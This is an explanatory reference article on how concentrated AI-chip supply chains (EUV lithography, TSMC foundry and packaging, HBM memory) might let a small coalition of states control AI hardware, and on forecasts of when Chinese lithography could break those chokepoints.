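# How long semiconductor chokepoints will keep AI coalition membership small

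## How AI chips are made, who controls each step, and what a small coalition needs

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large artificial intelligence models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors are the best-known examples, and the Chinese company Huawei makes its own, called Ascend. No country makes the most advanced chips by itself. American companies design most of them, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, South Korean companies supply most of the memory, and the factories use machines and chemicals from the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United States.

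A chokepoint is an unavoidable step in this chain that only a handful of firms or states can carry out. Because chokepoints exist, a coalition (a group of states that jointly control or oversee the hardware for advanced AI) could in principle stay small and still decide who gets that hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that computing power suits this kind of control, unlike data and algorithms, because states can withhold advanced chips through export controls and licences. Ansari also expects the opportunity to shrink. Meters built into chips, which would let the parties to a treaty check how much computing a data centre has done, might take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. Ansari thinks manufacturing may stay concentrated for roughly that long.

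### Design software

Every AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are the largest designers by components used, according to Epoch AI's chip supply dataset, *AI Chip Components*. Their engineers lay out billions of transistors with electronic design automation software. Three firms sell most of this software, and the market-research firm TrendForce put their 2024 market shares at 31 percent for Synopsys, 30 percent for Cadence and 13 percent for Siemens EDA. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA belongs to the German group Siemens.

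Economists condense shares like these into the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They write each firm's share *s* as a fraction of the market, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s*²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500, so dividing 10,000 by a score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI supply chain. Design software scored 2,030, equivalent to about five equal firms. TrendForce's percentages give the same result: 31² + 30² + 13² = 2,030. Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers that the statistics group as "others", so these scores are minimums.

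Estimates of the three firms' market shares differ. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share above 85 percent, counting the simulation company Ansys as part of Synopsys. A combined share of 85 percent puts the index at about 2,400 or higher, however the three firms divide it.

Design software is probably the weakest of the chokepoints. On data from about 2021, American suppliers held 96 percent of the design software market, but China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries all had meaningful shares of the market for designing logic chips. One reason, according to Lin in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, is that software and intellectual property are easier to transfer than physical equipment. The US Commerce Department still told the three main suppliers, including German-owned Siemens EDA, to stop selling to China without a licence in 2025, as TrendForce's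 *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025) reported.

### Lithography

Factories called fabs make chips on silicon wafers. Their most demanding machines do lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern, and optics shrink the image and focus it onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive photoresist. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes this sequence, which the fab repeats layer by layer until the transistors and their wiring are complete. ASML, a Dutch company, is the largest maker of these machines.

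The finest pattern that one exposure can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern, which is roughly the width of a line. Numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process, and ASML puts the physical limit for k₁ at 0.25. Engineers get closer to that limit by altering the mask to offset the distortions that printing will introduce and by adjusting the illumination to suit the pattern.

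Two kinds of machine matter for AI chips. Immersion DUV machines use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and send it through a film of water, which allows a higher aperture than air would. The best of them reach 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. With k₁ at 0.28 the formula gives

0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm.

EUV machines use extreme-ultraviolet light at 13.5 nm. Their standard aperture is only 0.33, but with k₁ at 0.32 the result is

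0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm.

EUV's aperture is four times smaller than immersion's, but its wavelength is fourteen times shorter, so it prints lines about a third as wide. Lowering k₁ cannot close that gap, because even at the physical limit of 0.25 an immersion machine cannot print below about 36 nm in a single exposure. The newest EUV machines raise the aperture to 0.55, which brings the half-pitch down to about 8 nm. eTesters' *EUV Lithography Systems*, an equipment listing, gives the same figures of 13 and 8 nm for the two EUV generations. A fab with only immersion machines can print finer features by exposing one layer several times, but this costs more and lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

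These numbers are different from node names, such as "7 nm" and "3 nm", which label generations of chipmaking process. Node names once referred to a dimension on the chip but no longer measure anything, so a machine that resolves 13 nm can make a "3 nm" chip.

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, so the index for that step is at its maximum of 10,000. In Lin's data, ASML has 91 percent of the market for immersion machines and Nikon of Japan has 9 percent. ASML relies on about 800 suppliers for its machines, according to *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026), a study from the Italian institute IAI. The optics come from Zeiss in Germany. An ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American firm Cymer, develops and builds the light source, according to Casteels's *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (2026).

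A few firms also dominate the markets for the tools and materials used alongside the scanner. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, make 96 percent of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* puts three Japanese companies' share of EUV photoresist at about 90 percent, while TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports* (2025) cites a press estimate of 95 percent for Japan as a whole. After printing, other tools deposit thin films and etch the pattern into them. Two American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research, hold 91 percent of the market for one important class of deposition tools, and they share the main etching markets with Tokyo Electron and Hitachi. The tool shares come from Lin and date from about 2021. Lin did not expect an update to change them dramatically, and the Emerging Technology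 Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* has since brought the underlying data up to 2024.

### Wafers, memory and packaging

Foundries make chips to other firms' designs, and TSMC of Taiwan is by far the largest. It took 75 percent of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 6 percent for Samsung of South Korea and 5 percent for SMIC of China (Counterpoint Research, 2026). TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put TSMC at 72.5 percent in the second quarter, close to Counterpoint's 73 percent. In *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), Tung, who represents Taiwan in Singapore, claims over 78 percent for Taiwan as a whole. That is plausible, since Taiwan's total also includes UMC and smaller foundries.

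All of these figures include cheap chips made on old processes. AI chips need the leading edge, meaning the most advanced nodes in volume production. TSMC's share of leading-edge production is roughly 90 percent, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Samsung and Intel are the other two leading-edge manufacturers. Akimitsu places 92 percent of leading-edge logic production in Taiwan itself, but that figure comes from a 2021 study, and TSMC's first Arizona fab has since started making 4 nm chips.

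A customer whom TSMC turns away has almost no alternative supplier, and CNAS estimates that a new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Buyers have already booked TSMC's 2 nm production through 2028.

The finished processor then needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) stacked and placed beside the processor. Cycles of boom and bust cut the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones, which also make all the HBM that market trackers count: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Akimitsu's index for HBM is 4,174, which corresponds to shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent at the end of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 percent, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 in the second quarter of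 2026 (the sum exceeds 100 because of rounding), which lowers the index to about 3,900.

That drop came from Samsung winning business from SK Hynix, and both are Korean, so it does not show that HBM has become easier to get from outside the group. Grouping the same shares by home country instead of by firm gives an index of about 7,200. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, reached 10 percent of the whole DRAM market in the same quarter, up from 4 percent a year before, but it does not appear in the HBM figures.

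Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the processor and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Nearly every major AI chip uses CoWoS. TSMC does about 90 percent of this kind of packaging, which gives this step a concentration index of 8,100.

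### The narrowest step

The index shows how heavily a market leans on its biggest suppliers. A coalition that wants to keep chips from an outsider has a stricter requirement, because a single small supplier left outside may be enough to let the outsider in. A simple counting rule, this reference's own, captures the point: a coalition can deny chips to outsiders if it contains every supplier of at least one unavoidable step. The smallest coalition able to do so therefore has as many members as there are states at the narrowest step. In symbols, if S(j) is the set of states that can supply step j, the minimum size is

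min over j of |S(j)|.

With present holders, the count looks like this.

| Step | Main suppliers | Index, by firm | States needed to close the step | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys 31%, Cadence 30%, Siemens EDA 13% | 2,030 | United States and Germany, plus the homes of many small suppliers | TrendForce |
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 | 1: Netherlands | Akimitsu |
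| Immersion DUV machines | ASML 91%, Nikon 9% | about 8,400 | 2: Netherlands, Japan | Lin |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC about 90%; Samsung and Intel | at least 8,100 | 3: Taiwan, South Korea, United States | CNAS |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | about 3,900 | 2: South Korea, United States | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC about 90% | 8,100 | Taiwan, plus the homes of whoever does the other 10% | Akimitsu |

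A higher index score does not always mean that fewer states can close a step. HBM scores less than half as high as packaging, yet two states can close HBM completely, while Taiwan alone cannot quite close packaging.

EUV lithography is the narrowest step because one country, the Netherlands, controls the supply of machines. The Dutch government could in principle keep any country from building leading-edge fabs, but keeping chips from that country may take more than one government. If the Netherlands refuses machines to China, TSMC can still sell China chips made on machines it already owns, unless the Dutch are also prepared to cut off TSMC. Withholding lithography machines mostly affects future capacity, while withholding a component works faster. If South Korea and the United States held back high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from chips meant for a particular buyer, the supply of those chips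 would stop once stocks ran out.

It is also unclear which country controls the EUV step. The optics and the light source are both essential, and each comes from a single country, Germany and the United States respectively, so either country could cut off EUV without Dutch help. Casteels argues that the United States holds the real power. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US government claims control over goods made abroad if they rely on American technology or software, and the Netherlands has nothing comparable. American markets and parts would also be much harder for the Netherlands to replace than Dutch consent would be for the United States. Casteels is responding to Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, who think that American dependence on Dutch cooperation gives Europe leverage.

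The record so far supports Casteels. Under American pressure, the Dutch government withdrew the licence for ASML's first EUV sale to China in 2019 and restricted further equipment in 2023. But it has rejected the MATCH Act and insists that export decisions are a national matter, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The bipartisan bill, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls with American ones before Washington could impose its own. *Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that nobody has tested empirically how far middle powers can turn a chokepoint into influence.

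Denying chips to others is easier than making them. A coalition that wants a secure supply of its own can still be small, but it needs friendly access to every step of production. Today that means at least six states: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

China can apply the same rule in the other direction. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips require, and it banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu shows why losing such an input matters even when its price is low. A price increase raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so if gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add a tenth of a percent. But with no gallium, nobody can make the chip. Akimitsu adds that gallium refining is concentrated but the raw material is not, so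 other countries could reduce their dependence by building their own refineries.

The rule also has a consequence for timing. Let t(j) be the date by which the excluded state can either supply step j itself or do without it. One closed step is enough for denial, so denial ends at the latest of these dates:

max over j of t(j).

Denial lasts as long as the most durable chokepoint holds, so the first one to fail may change very little. Suppose, purely for illustration, that China mastered advanced packaging in two years, HBM in four, and EUV machines in ten, with everything else done sooner. By the fourth year two chokepoints would have failed, but denial would last another six years. If EUV machines instead took four years and HBM took ten, denial would last just as long, but from year four the coalition could no longer rely on the Netherlands and would need South Korea and the United States.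 How long denial lasts therefore doesn't determine how few states it takes.

### How the number can change

If a friendly state starts supplying the step a coalition relies on, the coalition has to add it as a member, or outsiders can buy from it instead. A new supplier at any other step doesn't change the minimum number of members. For example, if a Japanese company began to sell HBM, cutting off HBM would take three states instead of two, but cutting off EUV would still take one. A new country with a leading-edge fab doesn't change the minimum either, as long as the fab runs on ASML's machines. Coalitions can also admit members for other reasons. Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain coalition, has grown while the chokepoints stayed narrow.

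A rival can also become a supplier, but mastering only some of the steps helps it much less than it may appear. If China made its own HBM and did its own packaging but could not print the wafers, it would still lack leading-edge chips. Once it can supply every step, or do without the ones it cannot supply, the coalition must either admit it or give up on denying it chips. The coalition can then no longer deny chips to third countries either, because China could sell to them.

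A coalition member may also become dispensable if chip production moves to another country. TSMC plans five more fabs in Arizona as part of a $165 billion investment. If enough of its leading-edge production and packaging moved there, the United States might no longer need Taiwan's agreement, provided that Washington, not Taipei, decided what those plants could ship.

Denial is a matter of degree, though the rule so far treats it as all or nothing. Whether a step is unavoidable depends on how good the chip needs to be. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that Chinese fabs are thought to be running over 300 of them. These fabs make Huawei's Ascend chips without EUV by exposing wafers several times, at higher cost and with lower yield. The coalition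 of one at the EUV step therefore denies China the best chips but not weaker ones.

To deny those as well, a coalition would have to cut off access to immersion lithography machines, which requires both the Netherlands and Japan, the two countries that the MATCH Act gives 150 days. Chinese fabs would still have the machines they already own, but the coalition could stop servicing them. IO+ reports that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, while critics of the bill expect Chinese chipmakers to take the machines apart and copy them.

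## Four answers to how long the concentration will last

Whether a law such as the MATCH Act would work depends on how fast Chinese companies could replace the machines and servicing it would cut off. Researchers disagree about how fast they could do so and how much it matters. Some expect chip production to stay concentrated into the late 2030s or longer, while others expect China to break the main chokepoints around 2030. Some think control over chips will become less effective whoever makes them, because a given AI capability needs less hardware each year. Others think politics decides which states join a coalition, within limits that the chokepoints set. Several of the writers below hold more than one of these views.

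### Concentration into the late 2030s or beyond

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The states that make advanced AI chips would sell them only to countries that meet international safety standards for AI. Such an agreement can start with a handful of members only if chip production stays concentrated, and Belfield thought this concentration "unlikely to change for the foreseeable future".

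Belfield's reason is that the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Several of its near-monopolists earn high margins, which should attract competitors, but those who tried have not displaced them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each sensitive nuclear item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. A country also cannot avoid depending on this supply chain by stockpiling chips, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years at most.

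Belfield gives no date. The main source for dates is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group better known for forecasting AI. The group compares Chinese progress with ASML's history and estimates the mid-2030s for Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips at commercial scale, and the late 2030s for EUV. It offers these dates as starting points to adjust in light of other evidence.

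Much of the case rests on tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down. People inside China's state-backed EUV project told Reuters in 2025 that their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. The prototype reportedly produces some EUV light but is far from making working chips.

Suppliers are another obstacle. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and the AI Futures Project counts 5,100 firms in ASML's supply network (IAI's figure of about 800 presumably covers a narrower group). One weak component can delay the whole machine. Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers led their fields before EUV work began, whereas many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university research. Chinese firms supply less than 1 percent of photoresist even for older kinds of DUV lithography, so a Chinese EUV machine might still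 need photoresist from Japan, and Japan could stop the machine from working by withholding it.

Toolmakers also need fabs to learn from. ASML improved its EUV machines by running real wafers with its customers for more than a decade before the machines earned money, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the work going. Chinese fabs have less experience to share with toolmakers. When a wafer is faulty, engineers have to work out whether the lithography machine or another step caused it, which is harder in a fab where many wafers fail for other reasons.

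The weakness of this argument is that it relies on a single case, ASML's history. ASML had to find out whether EUV lithography could work at all, whereas China already knows that it can.

### China breaks through around 2030

Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project leans toward a later date, but it gives most of the reasons for expecting a similar outcome.

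Chinese engineers can avoid ASML's mistakes. ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before settling on tin droplets, and China can start with tin. Chinese groups have hacked ASML, hired its staff, and bought or salvaged parts from its machines. The third phase of the Big Fund, China's national chip investment vehicle, is meant to deploy $48 billion, with lithography as a target. ASML's suppliers had to guess whether EUV would ever be profitable, but Chinese suppliers know the state wants it. They can also count on demand, which could exceed 100 machines a year in China, while ASML's early EUV sales were in the tens. AI may also help, first by writing some of the millions of lines of code these machines need and later by improving simulations and experiments.

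These are good reasons to expect China to move faster than ASML did. They support the 2030 date less well, because a "pre-commercial" machine can be many years from commercial production. ASML's EUV machines fitted that description from 2006 until 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 and commercial EUV production in China could still be a decade further off. Patel and the AI Futures Project disagree more clearly about DUV, where their forecasts are about five years apart, but even a "fully domestic" DUV machine might not be able to make 7 nm chips in volume.

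Chinese ambitions for 2030 are also modest. Prominent Chinese academics and executives, including some from the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC, have suggested that the five-year plan ending that year aim for stable production at 14 nm and a trial run of a 7 nm line that uses only domestic equipment. If the industry's advocates hope only for a trial line by 2030, commercial 7 nm production on Chinese machines alone looks unlikely by then.

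### Do export controls speed up substitution?

The case for an early breakthrough also relies on a claim about the controls themselves, that they push Chinese fabs to buy Chinese tools. A fab that can buy an ASML machine has little reason to risk a worse one. A simple inequality, this reference's own, shows how controls could change that. Suppose a fab would earn F from a foreign machine and L from a local one, and that it expects to obtain the foreign machine and keep it running with probability p. It does better with the local machine when

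L > p × F.

If the local machine earns 40 percent as much as the foreign one, the fab should switch once p falls below 0.4. Tighter controls lower p, and state subsidies raise L. The maker then uses data from every local machine in use to improve the next one, which raises L again.

Something like this has happened with other equipment. Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools have sold far more since the controls began, according to the AI Futures Project. Lithography has lagged, though SMIC is reportedly testing a domestic immersion machine. Outsiders don't know how large the tests are.

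The most careful evidence on how firms respond comes from an older American rule, the "China Rule" of 2007, which required licences for certain goods that could serve China's military. The US government had planned to restrict 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 restricted categories with firms that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories. Relative to the second group, affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent of their earlier average, and those from all countries fell by 55.4 percent. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications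 for related technology.

This is strong evidence that controls increase effort, but weaker evidence that they produce working substitutes. A firm can apply for a patent without having built a working machine, and none of the figures above measures whether the new technology matched the old imports. The comparison is also not random, because officials chose which products to drop partly by looking at military use and at whether other countries sold them, although matching similar firms gave supporting results. The firms that responded most were privately owned, whereas the state directs much of China's lithography programme.

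Formal models support a similar conclusion, that controls can backfire. In *A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021), a sanction at a chokepoint draws less productive firms into the market because they no longer have to compete with the sanctioned supplier. Unless nearly all suppliers, old and new, cooperate with the sanction, it fails in the long run and benefits foreign firms. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Jiho Yoon and colleagues (2026) in which very strict controls accelerate innovation in the rival country and very loose ones let evasion continue. The most effective controls in that model combine calibrated enforcement with compliance costs that firms can manage. We can't tell from these models whether the present controls on China are already too strict.

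Policy researchers have warned about this for years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote, argued that denying China AI chips strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain free of the United States, though doing so would be "incredibly challenging". The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) made the same point about incentives. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says that controls, tariffs and investment barriers together have already led China to "significantly accelerate" its drive for self-reliance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article suggesting that controls may speed up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to get more out of the chips they have. Those gains would come from better algorithms and wouldn't require any improvement in Chinese fabs.

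One good reply is that China wanted its own lithography long before the controls. The state backed a domestic DUV effort in 2002 and made EUV a national goal in 2015, four years before the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China. Another good reply is that the controls also deprive Chinese toolmakers of equipment they need. They can prove a new lithography machine only in a fab with good deposition, etching and measuring tools, and the controls cover many of those too.

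The controls have probably made Chinese firms try harder while making their task more difficult. The extra effort is likely to outweigh the added difficulty in steps where Chinese tools were already close to good enough, such as etching. In EUV lithography, China lacked more than money and willing customers, and there is little evidence that the controls have brought a Chinese machine much closer. Loosening the controls now would not simply reverse their effect, because Chinese firms have learned that Washington can cut them off. The Trump administration has allowed some chip sales to approved Chinese customers under revenue-sharing arrangements, and The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, reported critics' fears that American companies could be financing the competitors that will replace them.

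### When control of chips is not enough

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that whoever controls advanced chips controls advanced AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how governments could lose that control even if they kept the factories. He considers a scheme in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computation and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, leaving small clusters unmonitored.

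The scheme works only if dangerous models need large clusters and models trained below the limit are harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An outsider with a thousandth of the hardware that a capability needs today would therefore wait a little over six years at the slow rate and less than two at the fast one. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, control through chips would probably become infeasible.

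A model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 processors can run on a few, so a leaked or stolen copy would be useful to people who could never have trained it. Closing a chokepoint in chip production would do little to stop them from using it, because the chips needed to run the copy would already be in circulation.

Barnett still calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset that should be actively preserved". Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment and says that, at a minimum, governments should let it spread only to places likely to accept verification later. These controls matter because hardware and efficiency multiply each other, so an outsider with ten times as many untracked chips gains ten times as much from every improvement in algorithms. Keeping production concentrated provides more time, which Barnett would use to restrict some AI research as well, since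 restraint would otherwise last no more than a few months. Barnett largely agrees with Belfield about the factories, noting that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

But efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips. Belfield assumes that the best systems will keep needing more computation, and cites an estimate that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 did. If that holds, an outsider with few chips can reach last year's capabilities and still be far behind. Controlling chips therefore still helps a coalition that wants to stay ahead of a rival, as long as more computation produces better AI. But a coalition that wants to stop a particular dangerous capability from spreading fails as soon as an outsider reaches it, even if its members are far ahead by then. Belfield accepts part of this, and writes that significant algorithmic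 improvements would make proposals like the Secure Chips Agreement much less compelling.

### When politics decides who joins

The counting rule gives the smallest coalition that could deny chips to an outsider. Governments may want a larger one, or may fail to form even the smallest. Belfield thinks the countries that make chips and chipmaking tools support American export controls because they share Washington's worries about China and value their alliances with the United States. Belfield sees advantages in bringing China into an international AI agency, since all the main developers would then follow the same rules, but expects the rivalry between the two powers, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fears of espionage to keep China out. Those obstacles would remain even if China learned to make EUV machines.

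Barnett wants a different membership, also for a political reason. Dangerous AI built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a lasting halt would need the United States and China to agree, inspect each other and bring their allies along. This would be true even if ASML kept its monopoly for another fifty years. More governments would have to agree if AI development spread to more countries or if fewer countries sided clearly with one of the two powers. A war between the United States and China would rule out an agreement.

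Winning other countries' consent may also require a larger coalition than controlling the technology does. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets a few producers switch off the importers' hardware. Ansari also describes a proposal under which certain training runs would need approval from a majority of a chosen group of governments. The growth of Pax Silica is also consistent with coalitions expanding for political reasons.

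In a small experiment, *GPS-Bench* (2026) had language models play 13 governments, companies and other actors affected by the American chip controls of 2022. The models formed 77 coalitions, none of which included members from both the American and the Chinese side. When actors were required to include a partner from the rival side, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both. These coalitions made deals on older chips, market access and safety, but the actors still did not trade away the most advanced technology. This is weak evidence, because language models may just repeat what people have written about the rivalry, but it illustrates how the same supply chain can produce quite different coalitions under different political rules.

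The political view gives no dates, and it may understate how much the supply chain matters for bargaining. A coalition can carry on without a member that only buys chips, but it cannot easily replace one that controls part of the EUV step.

### How long is long enough?

A coalition needs its chokepoints to last until AI becomes powerful enough to be worth controlling, and then for as long as the coalition wants to keep control. Forecasts of when AI will become that powerful differ even more than forecasts about chips.

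At the early end, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has AI systems taking over AI research during 2027, though its forecasters have since revised their estimates. At the late end, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Those dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which the experts gave a median chance of 80 percent. They also use a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

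| Event | Forecast or scenario date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | 2027 | *AI 2027* scenario |
| Domestic Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines | by 2030 | Patel |
| Chip production too dispersed for control through hardware | about 2032 to 2036 | Ansari |
| Chinese immersion machines making 7 nm chips at commercial scale | mid-2030s | AI Futures Project |
| Chinese EUV machines at commercial scale | late 2030s | AI Futures Project |
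| Artificial general intelligence | 2047 to 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

If powerful AI arrives by about 2030, the EUV chokepoint will almost certainly still exist, even on Patel's forecast. Whether China masters EUV in 2037 or 2044 would then matter much less than how many chips it can make without EUV in the meantime. But the coalition's other tools would not be ready. On the development times Ansari uses, meters built into chips would not become widespread before late 2031 if work began in 2026, and a slower programme would take until 2034. That is later than Ansari's pessimistic date for the end of concentration but earlier than the optimistic one.

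If powerful AI arrives around 2050, the chokepoints will probably be gone by then, and a small coalition would no longer be able to deny chips to China. The latest date in the AI Futures Project's range for Chinese EUV lithography is 2044.

The disagreement between Patel and the AI Futures Project therefore matters most if powerful AI arrives between about 2030 and the early 2040s. One reason to take those years seriously is that governments could want to restrain AI well before it meets the institute's definition, for instance once it can do much of the work of AI research, which is one of Barnett's criteria for a dangerous system. Better AI could also speed up Chinese work on lithography, so if powerful AI arrives early, the chokepoints that a coalition would use to control it might end earlier too.

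The four views part on several questions of fact:

- When will Chinese fabs make saleable chips in volume on Chinese immersion machines, and later on Chinese EUV machines?
- How many useful AI chips can China make before then, given the memory and packaging it can obtain?
- How quickly is the hardware needed for a given capability falling, and do the most capable systems still need leading-edge chips?
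- Will new plants and new chipmaking countries give more governments control over a step that nobody can avoid?
- When coalitions add members, do they choose states that hold a chokepoint or states that bring something else?

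## How many AI chips China can make without EUV machines

Without EUV, China must make its AI chips on immersion DUV machines. In one exposure, these machines can print 40 nm lines at a pitch of 80 nm (the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next). The finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip need a pitch of about 40 nm, and newer processes need less. Chinese fabs achieve finer pitches with multipatterning, which builds one layer in several passes.

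### How multipatterning works

The simplest method splits a pattern between two masks. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the idea as overlaying several rough stencils to get one detailed image. The fab prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, and prints and etches the lines in between. If the second set lands 3 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 3 nm too narrow and 3 nm too wide. ASML's best immersion machines align one exposure with another to within about 2.5 nm, which is a large error when a line is 20 nm wide.

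For the finest layers, fabs use a method that needs less alignment:

1. The machine prints a row of temporary lines, for example 80 nm apart.
2. The fab covers them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines.
3. It removes the temporary lines. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the walls stand 40 nm apart.
4. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below.

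If the fab repeats steps 2 and 3 on the walls themselves, the pitch halves again. After *n* rounds,

final pitch = printed pitch / 2ⁿ.

An immersion machine's physical limit is a pitch of about 72 nm in a single exposure. One round of pitch halving (double patterning) lowers that to about 36 nm, and anything finer takes two rounds (quadruple patterning). Double patterning is enough for most of the fine layers at the 7 nm node, but more of them need quadruple patterning at 5 nm.

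Every round adds deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement, and any unevenness in the film changes the width of the finished lines. The walls also form continuous loops, which the fab has to cut into separate wires using more masks, and those masks do have to line up. Small losses at each step add up, so if 99.5 percent of chips survived each of 40 extra steps, only 82 percent would survive all 40.

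Extra exposures also take up time on the lithography machines. If a new process needed 80 exposures per wafer instead of 60, the same machines would finish a quarter fewer wafers. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware, while TSMC needs about three months on similar nodes.

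### What teardowns found in SMIC's chips

SMIC calls its recent 7 nm-class processes N+2 and N+3. Huawei's phone processors have used N+2 since 2023. TechInsights took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and reported in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that it was made on N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut through the same chip for SemiAnalysis and, in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, compared it with a chip made on N6, a TSMC process of the same class that uses some EUV.

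| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch of the finest wiring | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Distance between transistor gates | about 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard circuit cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |

SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6. To do this, SMIC uses quadruple patterning on the finest wiring, where TSMC needs only double patterning. Huawei's Kirin chip, made on N+3, is well behind the best phone processors, partly because of the process and partly because of Huawei's designs. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5.

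The two firms disagree about how much SMIC changed. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* reports that TechInsights saw little improvement in the transistors themselves. Ahmad and Wagner, however, measured gates almost 10 percent closer together. Both firms agree that N+3 is not equivalent to a 5 nm process.

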